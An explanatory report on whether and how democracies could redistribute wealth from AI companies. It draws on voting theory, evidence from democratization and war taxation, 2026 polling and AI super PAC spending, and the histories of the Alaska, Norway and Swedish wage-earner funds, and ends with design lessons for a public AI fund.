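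Some tax agreements can work without every country. Countries that buy AI could jointly adopt a digital services tax, which would make it harder for the United States to punish them one at a time. The European Union already negotiates trade as a bloc, though it needs every member's consent to adopt a common tax. A higher tax on profits requires agreement among the countries where AI companies have their parent companies and data centres. An agreement is easier to negotiate because there are few such countries, but the United States has the most to lose from sharing the revenue and could block it alone.

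## Whether democracies redistribute when wealth is concentrated

Even where the law lets a government redistribute AI wealth, it will do so only if voters want it to and politicians act on what voters want. Pessimists expect concentrated wealth to weaken voters' influence, but a standard economic theory predicts that voters will take more from the rich as the gap between the rich and everyone else grows.

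### What the median voter should want

*A Rational Theory of the Size of Government* (Meltzer and Richard, 1981) describes a country where everyone pays the same percentage of income in tax, the state divides the revenue equally, and voters choose the rate. Poorer people prefer higher rates, so the voter with the median income casts the deciding vote. A few very high incomes usually pull the mean above the median, so the median voter gains from some redistribution.

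Voters in the model also know that taxes discourage work. In a simple version, a tax at rate τ wastes τ²/2 of the mean income ȳ. Someone with income y ends up with

(1 − τ)y + τȳ − (τ²/2)ȳ.

Raising the rate slightly costs this person an amount proportional to y, brings back an amount proportional to ȳ, and wastes an amount proportional to τȳ. The three balance at

τ = 1 − y/ȳ.

A median voter who earns 75 percent of the mean prefers a rate of 25 percent. If AI pushed the median down to 40 percent of the mean, the preferred rate would rise to 60 percent. In the village with one owner, the rate would rise from 40 to 90 percent as wages fell from 60 to 10 percent of income.

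The prediction depends on the median voter's position, not on inequality in general. *Democracy, Redistribution and Inequality* (Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, 2013) illustrates this with the first two societies below, each with three groups of equal size. The third example applies the same formula to a society whose middle group has fallen far behind.

| Incomes of the three groups | Median as a share of the mean | Gini | Tax rate the median voter wants |
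|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3 and 7 | 75 percent | 0.28 | 25 percent |
| 0, 4 and 8 | 100 percent | 0.44 | 0 percent |
| 1, 1.6 and 9.4 | 40 percent | 0.47 | 60 percent |

AI that replaced office workers in the middle of the income range would create much more demand for redistribution than AI that impoverished only the bottom third.

Meltzer and Richard's theory has a poor record. Between 1980 and 2022, the median American household's income fell from about 84 to 70 percent of the mean. Their formula implies that the median voter's preferred tax rate rose from 16 to 30 percent, but total US taxes stayed at roughly a quarter of output. *Does the median voter model explain the size of government?* tested the theory on US states from 1979 to 1991 and found little support for it. *Inequality and the Size of Government* (Luo, Pickering and Santos Monteiro, 2017) notes that other researchers have often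 rejected the prediction too, and argues for separating inequality by its source. That would help in analyzing AI, because Meltzer and Richard's model contains no capital.

Voters may also misjudge how unequal their country is. Vladimir Gimpelson and Daniel Treisman reported in 2018 that, across countries, support for redistribution is related to perceived inequality but has little relation to actual inequality. A median voter who doesn't notice that AI owners' share of wealth is growing won't vote to tax them more.

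### What happened when countries became democratic

Acemoglu, Naidu and their co-authors also tested whether democracy itself leads to redistribution. They classified 184 countries as democratic or not in each year from 1960 to 2010, and compared countries whose classification changed with those whose classification didn't. This avoids the main weakness of comparing a democracy such as Sweden with an autocracy such as Saudi Arabia, which is that the two differ in many other ways.

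In the main estimate, tax revenue as a share of output rose by 11.7 percent in the five-year period after a country became democratic. About 27 percent of any change carried over from one period to the next, so the long-run increase was 11.7 / (1 − 0.27), or 16 percent. A country that had collected 16 percent of output in tax would end up collecting about 18.6 percent. Revenue had shown no unusual trend before the change to democracy, and it peaked about 15 years after.

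Inequality didn't clearly fall after countries democratized. One estimate put the long-run drop in the after-tax Gini coefficient at about 0.03, but it was too imprecise to rule out no change. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest several reasons. Rich people may capture the new democracy, the middle class may direct redistributed money to itself, or people whom the old regime kept out of good jobs may start earning very different amounts from one another.

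The evidence of elite capture matters most for AI. Where a few families owned most of the land, democracy tended to increase inequality, which fits Harrington's theory well. Taxes also rose less where the top tenth earned much more than the middle, the opposite of what Meltzer and Richard would predict, although total government revenue didn't show the same pattern.

But the study covers countries that gained or lost democracy, whereas the concern with AI is that ownership could become more concentrated in established democracies. The study also reports correlations and doesn't claim to prove cause and effect. Even if democracy caused the whole rise from 16 to 18.6 percent of output, that increase of 2.6 percentage points is far smaller than the 10 percent of output that a $1,000 monthly basic income would cost.

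### Why states taxed the rich after the world wars

Democracies have taxed the rich heavily before. The top US income tax rate rose from 7 percent in 1915 to 77 percent in 1918, though the 77 percent rate applied only to income above $1 million. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage examined income and inheritance taxes in twenty countries since 1800 to learn why governments made such changes.

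Scheve and Stasavage found that neither the spread of voting rights nor high inequality explained much of the rise in top tax rates. Rates rose most in countries that raised mass armies for the world wars, and much less in countries that stayed out. Scheve and Stasavage think the wars gave supporters of high taxes a convincing argument about fairness. Supporters could say that the state should take more from owners of capital because it was forcing ordinary young men to risk their lives while many owners stayed home and profited from the war. Political debates of the time contain many arguments of this kind.

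Governments at war also needed a lot of money, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the argument. Acemoglu and colleagues found no effect of war on tax revenue after 1960. Both results can be true, because few rich countries have fought wars with mass armies since then, and top rates can change while total revenue stays the same.

If Scheve and Stasavage are right, AI makes a return of heavy wartime taxes on the rich less likely, since a state that fights with drones doesn't have to ask millions of people for an equal sacrifice. Supporters of redistribution would need another reason why the rich owe everyone else compensation. Sanders argues that AI companies owe the public because they trained their models on its writing without paying for it. Losing a career to a machine trained on one's own work might be closer to a conscript's sacrifice than having an old blog post copied, but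 nobody has shown that either would win as much support for redistribution.

### Whose preferences become US policy

In *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined more directly whether government policy follows the preferences of the rich. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about between 1981 and 2002. For each, they estimated support among people at the median income and at the 90th percentile, recorded the positions of major interest groups, and checked whether the government adopted the change within four years.

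"Testing Theories of American Politics" found that the preferences of the average citizen had almost no effect on policy after controlling for the views of the affluent and of interest groups. The government adopted a change about 18 percent of the time when one in five affluent people supported it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did.

Other researchers dispute what Gilens and Page's results mean. Omar Bashir pointed out in 2015 that middle-income and affluent people usually wanted the same things, which makes their influence hard to separate. When Bashir ran Gilens and Page's method on simulated data, it tended to underestimate the influence of average citizens. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reported in 2017 that majorities of the two groups disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 proposals. The affluent got the result they wanted on 53 percent of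 those and the middle on 47 percent, a difference of about 11 policies in two decades. Gilens and Page replied that people who win mainly because richer people agree with them don't have much power of their own.

Gilens and Page's study can't measure the power of AI's owners, because it uses people at the 90th income percentile to represent the affluent, and they are closer to a well-paid engineer than to a billionaire. These people live mainly on wages, so AI could cost them their incomes too. They might then join middle-income people in wanting to tax a much smaller group of owners. The study found that proposals with affluent support were far more likely to be adopted.

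Delay would still favour AI companies' shareholders, who keep the wealth from AI if Congress does nothing. Gilens and Page found that even policy changes supported by 80 percent of the public happened only about 43 percent of the time.

### Support in polls and in Congress

In a June 2026 survey of 1,690 American adults, 69 percent favoured moving half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, Stanciuc reports. Support was still 64 percent when the question named Sanders as the plan's backer (Diamant, 2026, *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows*).

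Fortune (2026) reported that Sanders nevertheless introduced his bill without any official cosponsors. Within a week, *Tell Congress*, a petition on the website of the progressive campaign group MoveOn, asked lawmakers to pass it. Some members of the Trump administration also liked the idea of public stakes but disagreed about the form. Fortune, citing Semafor, wrote that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick supported a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump accounts.

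Answering a survey commits people to nothing, and most respondents had probably never heard a long argument against the plan. California's billionaire tax was a harder test, because voters rejected it after a $378 million campaign against it. OpenAI's talks with the White House could also weaken support for the Sanders bill without a public fight, because a company that has volunteered 5 percent can argue that taking 50 percent is unnecessary.

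### AI money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors played a large role in the 2026 midterms through super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026) reports that these groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. They also spent heavily in state elections, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026).

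The money came from two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national standard. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna jointly gave another $25 million. Public First wants stronger safeguards. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million, and Anthropic gave millions to a related non-profit on condition that it didn't spend the money on elections, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026).

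| Race | Spending by AI groups | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York's 12th District, Democratic primary | Leading the Future: $8.1 million against Alex Bores; Public First: about $15 million for Bores | Bores lost |
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre group: $4.8 million for Darline Graham | Graham lost |
| Florida's 25th District | Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
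| Colorado's 8th District | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |

Leading the Future got the result it wanted in New York when Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. In South Carolina, the Democratic winner attacked Graham over the money with the nickname "Data Center Darline". Sledge found that by late October, only 5 percent of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the election with just over $20 million unspent.

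Overall win rates are a poor guide to whether money works, because super PACs can back candidates who are certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency super PAC and a model for the AI groups. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. According to *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026), the side with crypto or AI money lost nine of the twelve competitive general-election races that had a result by the next morning.

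These defeats don't show that money has no effect. Democrats did very well in 2026, so many Republicans would have lost no matter how much anyone spent on them. Money can also work by frightening politicians who are never targeted.

More importantly, the AI groups weren't campaigning about redistribution. Leading the Future mainly wanted to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who supported them (Stan 2026, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*). Owners would have far more reason to spend against a bill that took half of their shares. The $79 million that AI groups spent on Congress is about 0.001 percent of the $7 trillion that Sanders's fund would hold. California's billionaires spent nearly five times that $79 million on a successful campaign against one state tax.

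### Reforms to protect voters' influence

Bell and Korinek want public campaign funding partly so that politicians depend less on rich donors. Seattle has tried an unusual version since 2017, giving each resident four $25 vouchers to donate to candidates for city office. The economists Alan Griffith and Thomas Noonen compared Seattle with similar cities and found that the vouchers increased the number of donors by about 350 percent and the number of candidates by 86 percent. Higher participation doesn't prove that the city adopted policies that poorer residents preferred.

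Mitchell Kilborn and Arjun Vishwanath found that US state legislators who ran with full public campaign funding represented their districts' views less closely than other legislators did. This may be because publicly funded candidates no longer need to win over moderate donors.

Limits on campaign spending might do more than extra public money. Eric Avis and colleagues studied Brazil's caps on spending in mayoral elections and found that tighter caps attracted more candidates, who were less wealthy on average, and made incumbents less likely to be reelected. They found no clear short-term change in education or health policy. Congress couldn't copy the caps because the US Supreme Court has rejected mandatory limits on campaign spending since 1976. Vouchers would give candidates another source of money but leave super PACs free to outspend them.

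Limits on moving between government and industry address influence that comes from personal connections. Jordi Blanes i Vidal and colleagues found that lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator lost 24 percent of their income when that senator left office, which suggests that clients had been paying for the connection as well as for expertise. AI companies also recruit from government. Fortune reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had hired the former Army secretary Dan Driscoll two months after he resigned.

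A long ban on such moves would make those connections less valuable, but it could also keep AI experts out of government. Officials also don't always go easy on future employers. Ed deHaan and colleagues found that lawyers at the US financial regulator who later joined firms defending its targets had generally enforced the rules more aggressively, perhaps to show their skill, though this was not true of lawyers based in Washington. A waiting period before former officials can lobby their old colleagues therefore has better support than a ban on working in the industry.

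Citizens' assemblies try to bypass donors and lobbyists. Organisers choose ordinary people by lot, have them hear from experts, and ask for recommendations. In Ireland, an assembly recommended legalising abortion, and 66 percent of voters agreed in a 2018 referendum. In France, 150 citizens spent months on climate policy and proposed a 4 percent levy on dividends from companies that paid out more than €10 million a year. President Emmanuel Macron had promised to pass on their proposals unfiltered, but he rejected the levy in 2020, saying it would discourage investment.

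Participatory budgeting, another of Bell and Korinek's proposals, gives residents a direct say over part of a public budget. Sónia Gonçalves found that Brazilian cities that adopted it spent more on health and sanitation, and that infant mortality fell. This is the best evidence that any of these reforms can move money towards poorer people, though residents were dividing funds the city already had. To tax AI companies, an assembly would need the power to send its proposal to a referendum without a president's approval, and it would probably face a campaign like the one in California.

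## What past public funds show

A law that shares AI wealth has to survive later changes of government. Alaska has paid its residents a dividend from oil wealth since 1982. Norway has saved its oil income in a fund that is now the world's largest sovereign wealth fund. In 1984 Sweden launched funds that bought company shares on behalf of workers, but a new government began dismantling them in 1991. The two oil funds have produced far more income, but the Swedish funds grew out of the Meidner plan, the closest precedent for making companies hand over shares to shift power.

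### Alaska's fund and its dividend

After Alaska's legislators quickly spent an early oil windfall of nearly $900 million, voters amended the state constitution in 1976 to save part of the state's future oil income. At least 25 percent of the state's royalties and similar income from oil and minerals must go into the Permanent Fund. The state may use the principal only for investments that produce income, and spending it would take another amendment. The fund is now worth $91.9 billion, according to Alaska News' *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state* (2026), or about $124,000 for each Alaskan.

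The amendment let the legislature decide how to use the income from those investments, and the legislature created a yearly dividend by ordinary law. The formula adds up the fund's net income over five years, takes 21 percent of the total, and divides half of that among eligible residents. If the fund earned $4 billion a year and 600,000 people qualified, each would get $3,500. Children receive the same amount as adults. Payments rose from a low of $331 in 1984 to $2,072 in 2015.

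In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend reduced work. They compared Alaska with a blend of data from other states that closely matched Alaska before the payments began. They found no effect on the share of Alaskans with jobs, but the share working part-time was 1.8 percentage points, or 17 percent, higher than in the comparison. Some people may have cut their hours, while others may have taken a part-time job instead of staying out of work.

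Earlier research implied that the extra income alone would reduce the employment rate by about 1.7 percentage points. Jones and Marinescu think recipients offset this by spending the money locally, which led shops and restaurants to hire. Because the dividend is permanent and covers a whole state, it is better evidence about a national basic income than a three-year trial of 1,000 people. But it brings the average family only about $3,900 a year, so it can't show how people would respond to $12,000 per adult.

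The dividend has also reduced poverty. Matthew Berman and Random Reamey of the University of Alaska estimated in 2016 that it kept 15,000 to 25,000 people above the poverty line each year, or roughly 2 to 3 percent of the population. They compared incomes with and without the payment, assuming that it didn't change how much people earned.

### The 2016 veto

In 2016 Alaska's legislature followed the formula and set aside $1.362 billion for dividends. Oil revenue had collapsed, and Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of that. Each resident got $1,022 instead of about $2,000. Walker later said the cut was necessary to ensure future dividends (Associated Press, 2017).

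A state senator and two former legislators sued, arguing that the 1976 amendment allowed the state to pay the dividend automatically, without a yearly appropriation that a governor could veto. The Alaska Supreme Court rejected this argument in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Alaska's constitution bars the state from reserving revenue for a special purpose, because its framers wanted elected officials to weigh every use of public money against the others each year. The court held that the 1976 amendment exempts money going into the fund from this rule, but not income coming out. The dividend therefore needs a new appropriation every year, regardless of the formula.

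The legislature has since set the amount itself. It paid $3,284 in 2022, including energy relief, and $1,000 plus $200 for energy costs in 2026, according to *Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026). The first dividend, in 1982, was also $1,000, and prices have more than tripled since. The 2026 payments cost about $720 million, less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion the fund sent to the state in its latest financial year. The fund now supplies about two-thirds of the revenue legislators can spend freely.

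Alaskans tried to defend the dividend. In a 1999 advisory vote, 83 percent opposed using some of the fund's earnings to pay for government. In 2018, two years after the veto, they elected a governor, Mike Dunleavy, who had promised to restore the full formula. But Alaska has no state income tax or statewide sales tax, so a larger dividend meant less money for schools and other services unless legislators introduced a tax. Many voters wanted the dividend, the services and no new taxes, and the legislature cut the dividend.

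### Norway's fund

Norway's fund was worth 22,014 billion kroner on 30 September 2026, according to NRK's *Negativ avkastning for oljefondet i tredje kvartal* (2026). That is about $2.45 trillion, or roughly $435,000 per Norwegian, at the exchange rate implied by Asharq Al-Awsat's *Norway Sovereign Wealth Fund Loses Over $30 Bn in 3rd Quarter* (2026). The state's oil and gas income goes into the fund by law, and money comes out only when parliament votes to transfer it to the national budget.

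Under a rule that has guided those votes since 2001, the government should over time spend only the fund's expected real return, which it now puts at 3 percent a year. The actual return from 1998 to 2025 averaged 4.3 percent after inflation and costs, according to Norges Bank Investment Management's *Annual report 2025*. Governments may spend more in a recession and less in a boom, and in 2020 the government spent more than 3 percent because of the pandemic. The rule is a political commitment that parliament could drop by majority vote, but governments of both left and right have kept it.

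Withdrawing three percent of Norway's sovereign wealth fund each year would now provide about $13,000 per Norwegian, slightly more than a basic income of $1,000 a month would cost. Norway doesn't pay citizens a dividend like this. Money from the fund helps pay for the national budget, including hospitals and pensions, so parliament decides how citizens benefit from it.

Three bodies share responsibility for the fund. Parliament sets the legal framework. The Ministry of Finance chooses the overall strategy, such as how much to hold in shares, and writes a mandate. Norges Bank Investment Management, an arm of the central bank, then selects investments within that mandate, according to its *Government Pension Fund Global Half-year report 2026* (2026). A minister who wanted to help a particular company would have to change the published mandate or openly pressure the bank.

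The fund also invests only outside Norway, so it can't rescue a struggling Norwegian shipyard, and it loses little when Norwegian regulators fine a Norwegian company. An American fund that owned American AI companies would lack both protections.

For ethical reasons, Norway's fund excludes makers of tobacco and certain weapons, companies that depend heavily on coal, and companies responsible for serious human rights abuses, corruption or environmental damage. A separate Council on Ethics recommends exclusions and Norges Bank decides, but politics still affects the process. In November 2025, parliament protected the fund's returns by pausing new ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed the rules. The finance minister had warned that the rules could force the fund to sell some of its largest technology holdings.

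The fund can influence companies but not control them. It may hold at most 10 percent of a company's voting shares, and on average it owns about 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies. It publishes its votes five days before each shareholder meeting. In November 2025 it voted against a Tesla pay package worth up to $1 trillion for Elon Musk, but shareholders approved it with more than 75 percent of the votes cast.

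### Meidner's plan for Sweden

Swedish unions negotiated similar pay rises across the economy, which helped workers in weak companies but left the most profitable companies paying less than they could afford. In 1975 Rudolf Meidner and Anna Hedborg, researchers at the main union confederation, proposed that workers collectively receive part of this extra profit as shares, instead of all of it going to existing shareholders. The confederation adopted their plan in 1976.

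Ikebe (2022), in *Contradictions of Social Democracy*, describes how it would have worked. Every company above a threshold of 50 or 100 employees would issue new voting shares worth 20 percent of its yearly profit to funds run by the unions. The money would stay in the company, and the funds could never sell the shares. Suppose a company worth 100 million kronor earns 10 million. It issues shares worth 2 million, so the other owners' fraction shrinks to 1/1.02, or about 98 percent of what it was. If profits are a fraction p of the company's value each year, after t years the funds own about

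1 − 1 / (1 + 0.2p)^t.

The plan's own projections are close to this formula:

| Yearly profit | Funds' share after 10 years | After 20 years | After 35 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 9 percent | 18 percent | 29 percent |
| 10 percent | 17 percent | 32 percent | 49 percent |
| 15 percent | 24 percent | 43 percent | 62 percent |
| 20 percent | 30 percent | 52 percent | 72 percent |

The most profitable companies would change hands first. Effective control could come with well under 50 percent of the shares, because a united minority can often outvote scattered shareholders. At Volvo, planners expected workers to gain working control in five years and a majority within twenty, according to OnLabor's *A Swedish Answer to Labor's $8 Trillion Question*.

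Meidner wanted this result. He told a union magazine that "we cannot change society without also changing ownership" (Westerberg, 2022, *From Marxist Venture to Venture Capitalists*). The plan gave individual workers nothing to sell or spend, and dividends would pay for workers' education, research and cultural activities. In a 1975 survey, 95 percent of the union members who responded preferred these shared uses to cash for individuals, but by 1981 the president of the powerful metalworkers' union was demanding benefits that each worker would feel directly.

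### What Sweden enacted

The leaders of the Social Democratic Party, the unions' political ally, never accepted Meidner's plan. In 1981 they replaced it with a version in which companies would pay cash and the funds would buy shares on the market. Existing owners could then limit the funds' growth by refusing to sell.

Employers campaigned hard against even this version. Between September 1981 and August 1982, public opposition rose from 38 to 57 percent and support fell from 27 to 15 percent. The Social Democrats won the 1982 election anyway, because voters cared more about jobs and the economy. On 4 October 1983, between 75,000 and 100,000 people marched against the funds in one of the largest demonstrations in Swedish history. Parliament passed the law that December.

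Historians disagree about who defeated the original plan. Westerberg argues that uncompromising business resistance pushed the party to keep weakening its proposals. Ikebe blames the party's leaders, who wanted to keep a mostly private economy, and the lack of any organised movement strong enough to overrule them. The timing supports Ikebe's account, because the most intense business campaign came after the party had abandoned the compulsory share issue. But employers had been campaigning since 1978, and party leaders already thought the plan would cost them votes, so fear of a business campaign may have influenced them before the largest one began.

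The 1983 law created five regional funds. A 20 percent tax on profits above 500,000 kronor and a small payroll charge financed them until 1990. Union representatives held seven of the nine seats on each board. No fund could have more than 8 percent of the votes in a listed company, and it could pass half of its votes to the local union. The five funds together could have reached 40 percent, but they never combined their votes in this way.

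By the end of 1991, Sweden's wage-earner funds held 2.6 percent of the Stockholm stock market. Some owners still resisted their involvement. The majority owner of the clothing company H&M, for example, refused to let one fund appoint an outside candidate to the board. The unions gained little influence over companies, as *Swedish wage-earner funds* (Pontusson and Kuruvilla, 1992) also concluded.

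The funds' financial record was reasonable. They were supposed to pay the pension system a real return of 3 percent a year, and by the end of 1989 they were 7.7 billion kronor ahead of that target. A fall in share prices left them 2.3 billion short by 1991. One government agency found that they trailed a comparable share index by 5 percent over their lifetime, and another put the gap at 1.5 percent. Inexperienced boards, a ban on foreign investments and hostility from other investors probably all contributed.

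### How Sweden abolished the funds

A centre-right coalition won the 1991 election, and its first bill dismantled the funds. Prime Minister Carl Bildt announced this on 4 October, the eighth anniversary of the great march. Westerberg describes the decision as ideological, and poor returns don't explain it.

The new government then made sure that nobody could bring the funds back. Instead of keeping the shares in the pension system, it divided the money among research foundations and two venture capital companies. Firms that had paid the profits tax received shares in those companies or their regional funds. When the Social Democrats returned to power in 1994, there was almost nothing left to revive. One of the venture capital companies, Bure, later invested heavily in private hospitals and schools, so money from a plan to replace private ownership helped to finance it.

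Few Swedes had much to lose from abolition, because the funds' returns went into the general pension system and nobody received direct payments from them. By the 1985 election, voters ranked the funds only sixteenth among the issues that mattered to them. Opponents kept marching every October, though in smaller numbers, and supporters had no comparable reason to organise.

### Income, control and survival

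| | Alaska | Norway | Sweden, 1984–1991 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of assets | Royalties on state-owned oil | Taxes on oil profits and income from state stakes | Taxes on profits and payrolls |
| Use of votes | To protect returns | Minority votes on pay, boards and similar matters | A small voice for unions |
| Who gets the payout | Residents and the state budget | The national budget | The pension system |
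| Legal protection | The constitution protects the principal, but not the dividend | Ordinary law and a cross-party spending rule | Ordinary law |
| Outcome | The fund survived, but the dividend shrank | Both fund and rule survived | The next government of the other side abolished them |

The two funds that lasted, Alaska's and Norway's, have generated income for decades. Both have left private owners in charge of companies, and neither has been used to decide what companies produce or whom they employ. Meidner's plan would have tested public control, but it never became law. The funds Sweden did create had little power but still met fierce resistance, probably because business owners saw them as a first step towards Meidner's plan. An AI fund with large voting stakes would likely meet at least as much resistance, even if its designers carefully separated it from politicians.

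The three cases also differ in too many ways to isolate one cause of survival. Norway had trusted institutions and broad agreement among its parties, while Sweden's funds divided the parties from the start. Like many other countries, Sweden was moving towards freer markets in the 1980s, so its funds might have been abolished even with a better design.

### How AI differs from oil

Norway and Alaska could claim oil income with little dispute because the state already owned the oil. Companies knew this when they applied to drill. Private investors and employees built the AI companies, mostly without warning that the public would later claim half the shares. Sanders's argument about training data gives the public some claim, but that claim is much less settled than ownership of an oil field.

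Oil also stays where it is. Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent, and if one company leaves, another can drill in the same place. The high rate is easier to accept because Norway's special oil tax has worked like a cash-flow tax since 2022. An AI company, by contrast, can build its next data centre abroad, and a founder can start the next company there. Some American AI companies would stay to be near their staff, customers and investors, but a government can't rely on that as much as it can rely on an oil field staying in place.

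AI assets lose value faster than oil, and this is the difference that matters most for a fund's design. A government that dislikes the current price of oil can leave it in the ground. An AI model may be obsolete in two years, and the chips that run it soon afterwards, so a government that waits for better terms could miss most of the income from that generation of technology. Shares in AI companies last longer than any one model because the companies keep developing new ones, but the companies that lead today may fall behind.

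Oil funds deal with a similar risk by turning income from a resource that runs out into a diverse set of investments. Alaska's annual oil revenue equalled 12.2 percent of its fund's value in 1982 but only 0.6 percent in 2016, so the dividend no longer depended much on new oil. An AI fund could likewise sell some of its AI shares each year and buy shares in other industries. But selling would reduce its votes and some of its insurance, so a fund created to control AI companies would have to keep its AI shares and accept the risk.

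### Rules that would help a fund last

Alaska's experience suggests protecting the payment as strongly as the capital. Alaska's dividend formula has no effect until legislators vote for the payment. By contrast, permanent law authorises American Social Security benefits, which continue unless Congress changes that law. An AI dividend could use the same default, so that opponents would need a majority to cut it. In Alaska, a single governor halved the payment by veto, and supporters needed three-quarters of the legislators to override him.

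A future legislature may need money set aside for dividends to respond to a pandemic or fund schools, so Alaska's framers had a good reason to dislike earmarking. One compromise would be to guarantee a minimum dividend and let legislators decide how to use the rest. A fund that also pays for ordinary government will come under less pressure if the state has other taxes.

The payout formula should set a modest rate and adjust slowly. Norway's 3 percent rate leaves room for disappointing returns. If a fund earned 4.3 percent after inflation but paid out 5 percent, it would lose about 30 percent of its real value in fifty years. At Norway's rate, the $7 trillion fund in the Sanders bill would pay each American about $620 a year instead of $1,029.

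Basing payments on a fund's average value over several years softens the shocks. Suppose a fund pays 5 percent of its five-year average. If it is worth $100 billion for four years and then falls to $50 billion, the payment drops from $5 billion to $4.5 billion. Without averaging, it would drop to $2.5 billion. The payment will keep falling if prices don't recover, but people and legislators have time to adjust. This would be especially useful for a fund invested heavily in AI shares.

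Regular payments also give people a reason to defend the fund. In a 2017 survey that Jones and Marinescu cite, 40 percent of Alaskans said the dividend had made a great deal or quite a bit of difference in their lives. Sweden's funds had no such supporters. Norway's fund has lasted without individual payments, but it had an agreement between political parties that an American AI fund would probably lack. Even Alaska's recipients couldn't keep the dividend at its full level, so payments should supplement legal protection rather than replace it.

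A fund that acquires its shares slowly gives opponents many chances to stop it. Sweden then held elections every three years, and at a typical company earning 10 percent a year, Meidner's funds would have needed about 35 years, or a dozen elections, to reach a majority. Taking half of the shares at once would avoid the wait but provoke the strongest opposition at the start, when the fund has no recipients to defend it. A smaller initial stake that soon pays a visible dividend looks safer, though it would shift less power.

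Sweden's government also made its change in ownership hard to reverse by dispersing the assets among so many new owners that a later government would have had to take them back from each one. A government that wanted public ownership to last could likewise move some of a fund's shares into individual accounts. People would probably keep these accounts even if the fund closed, as British children kept their Child Trust Funds.
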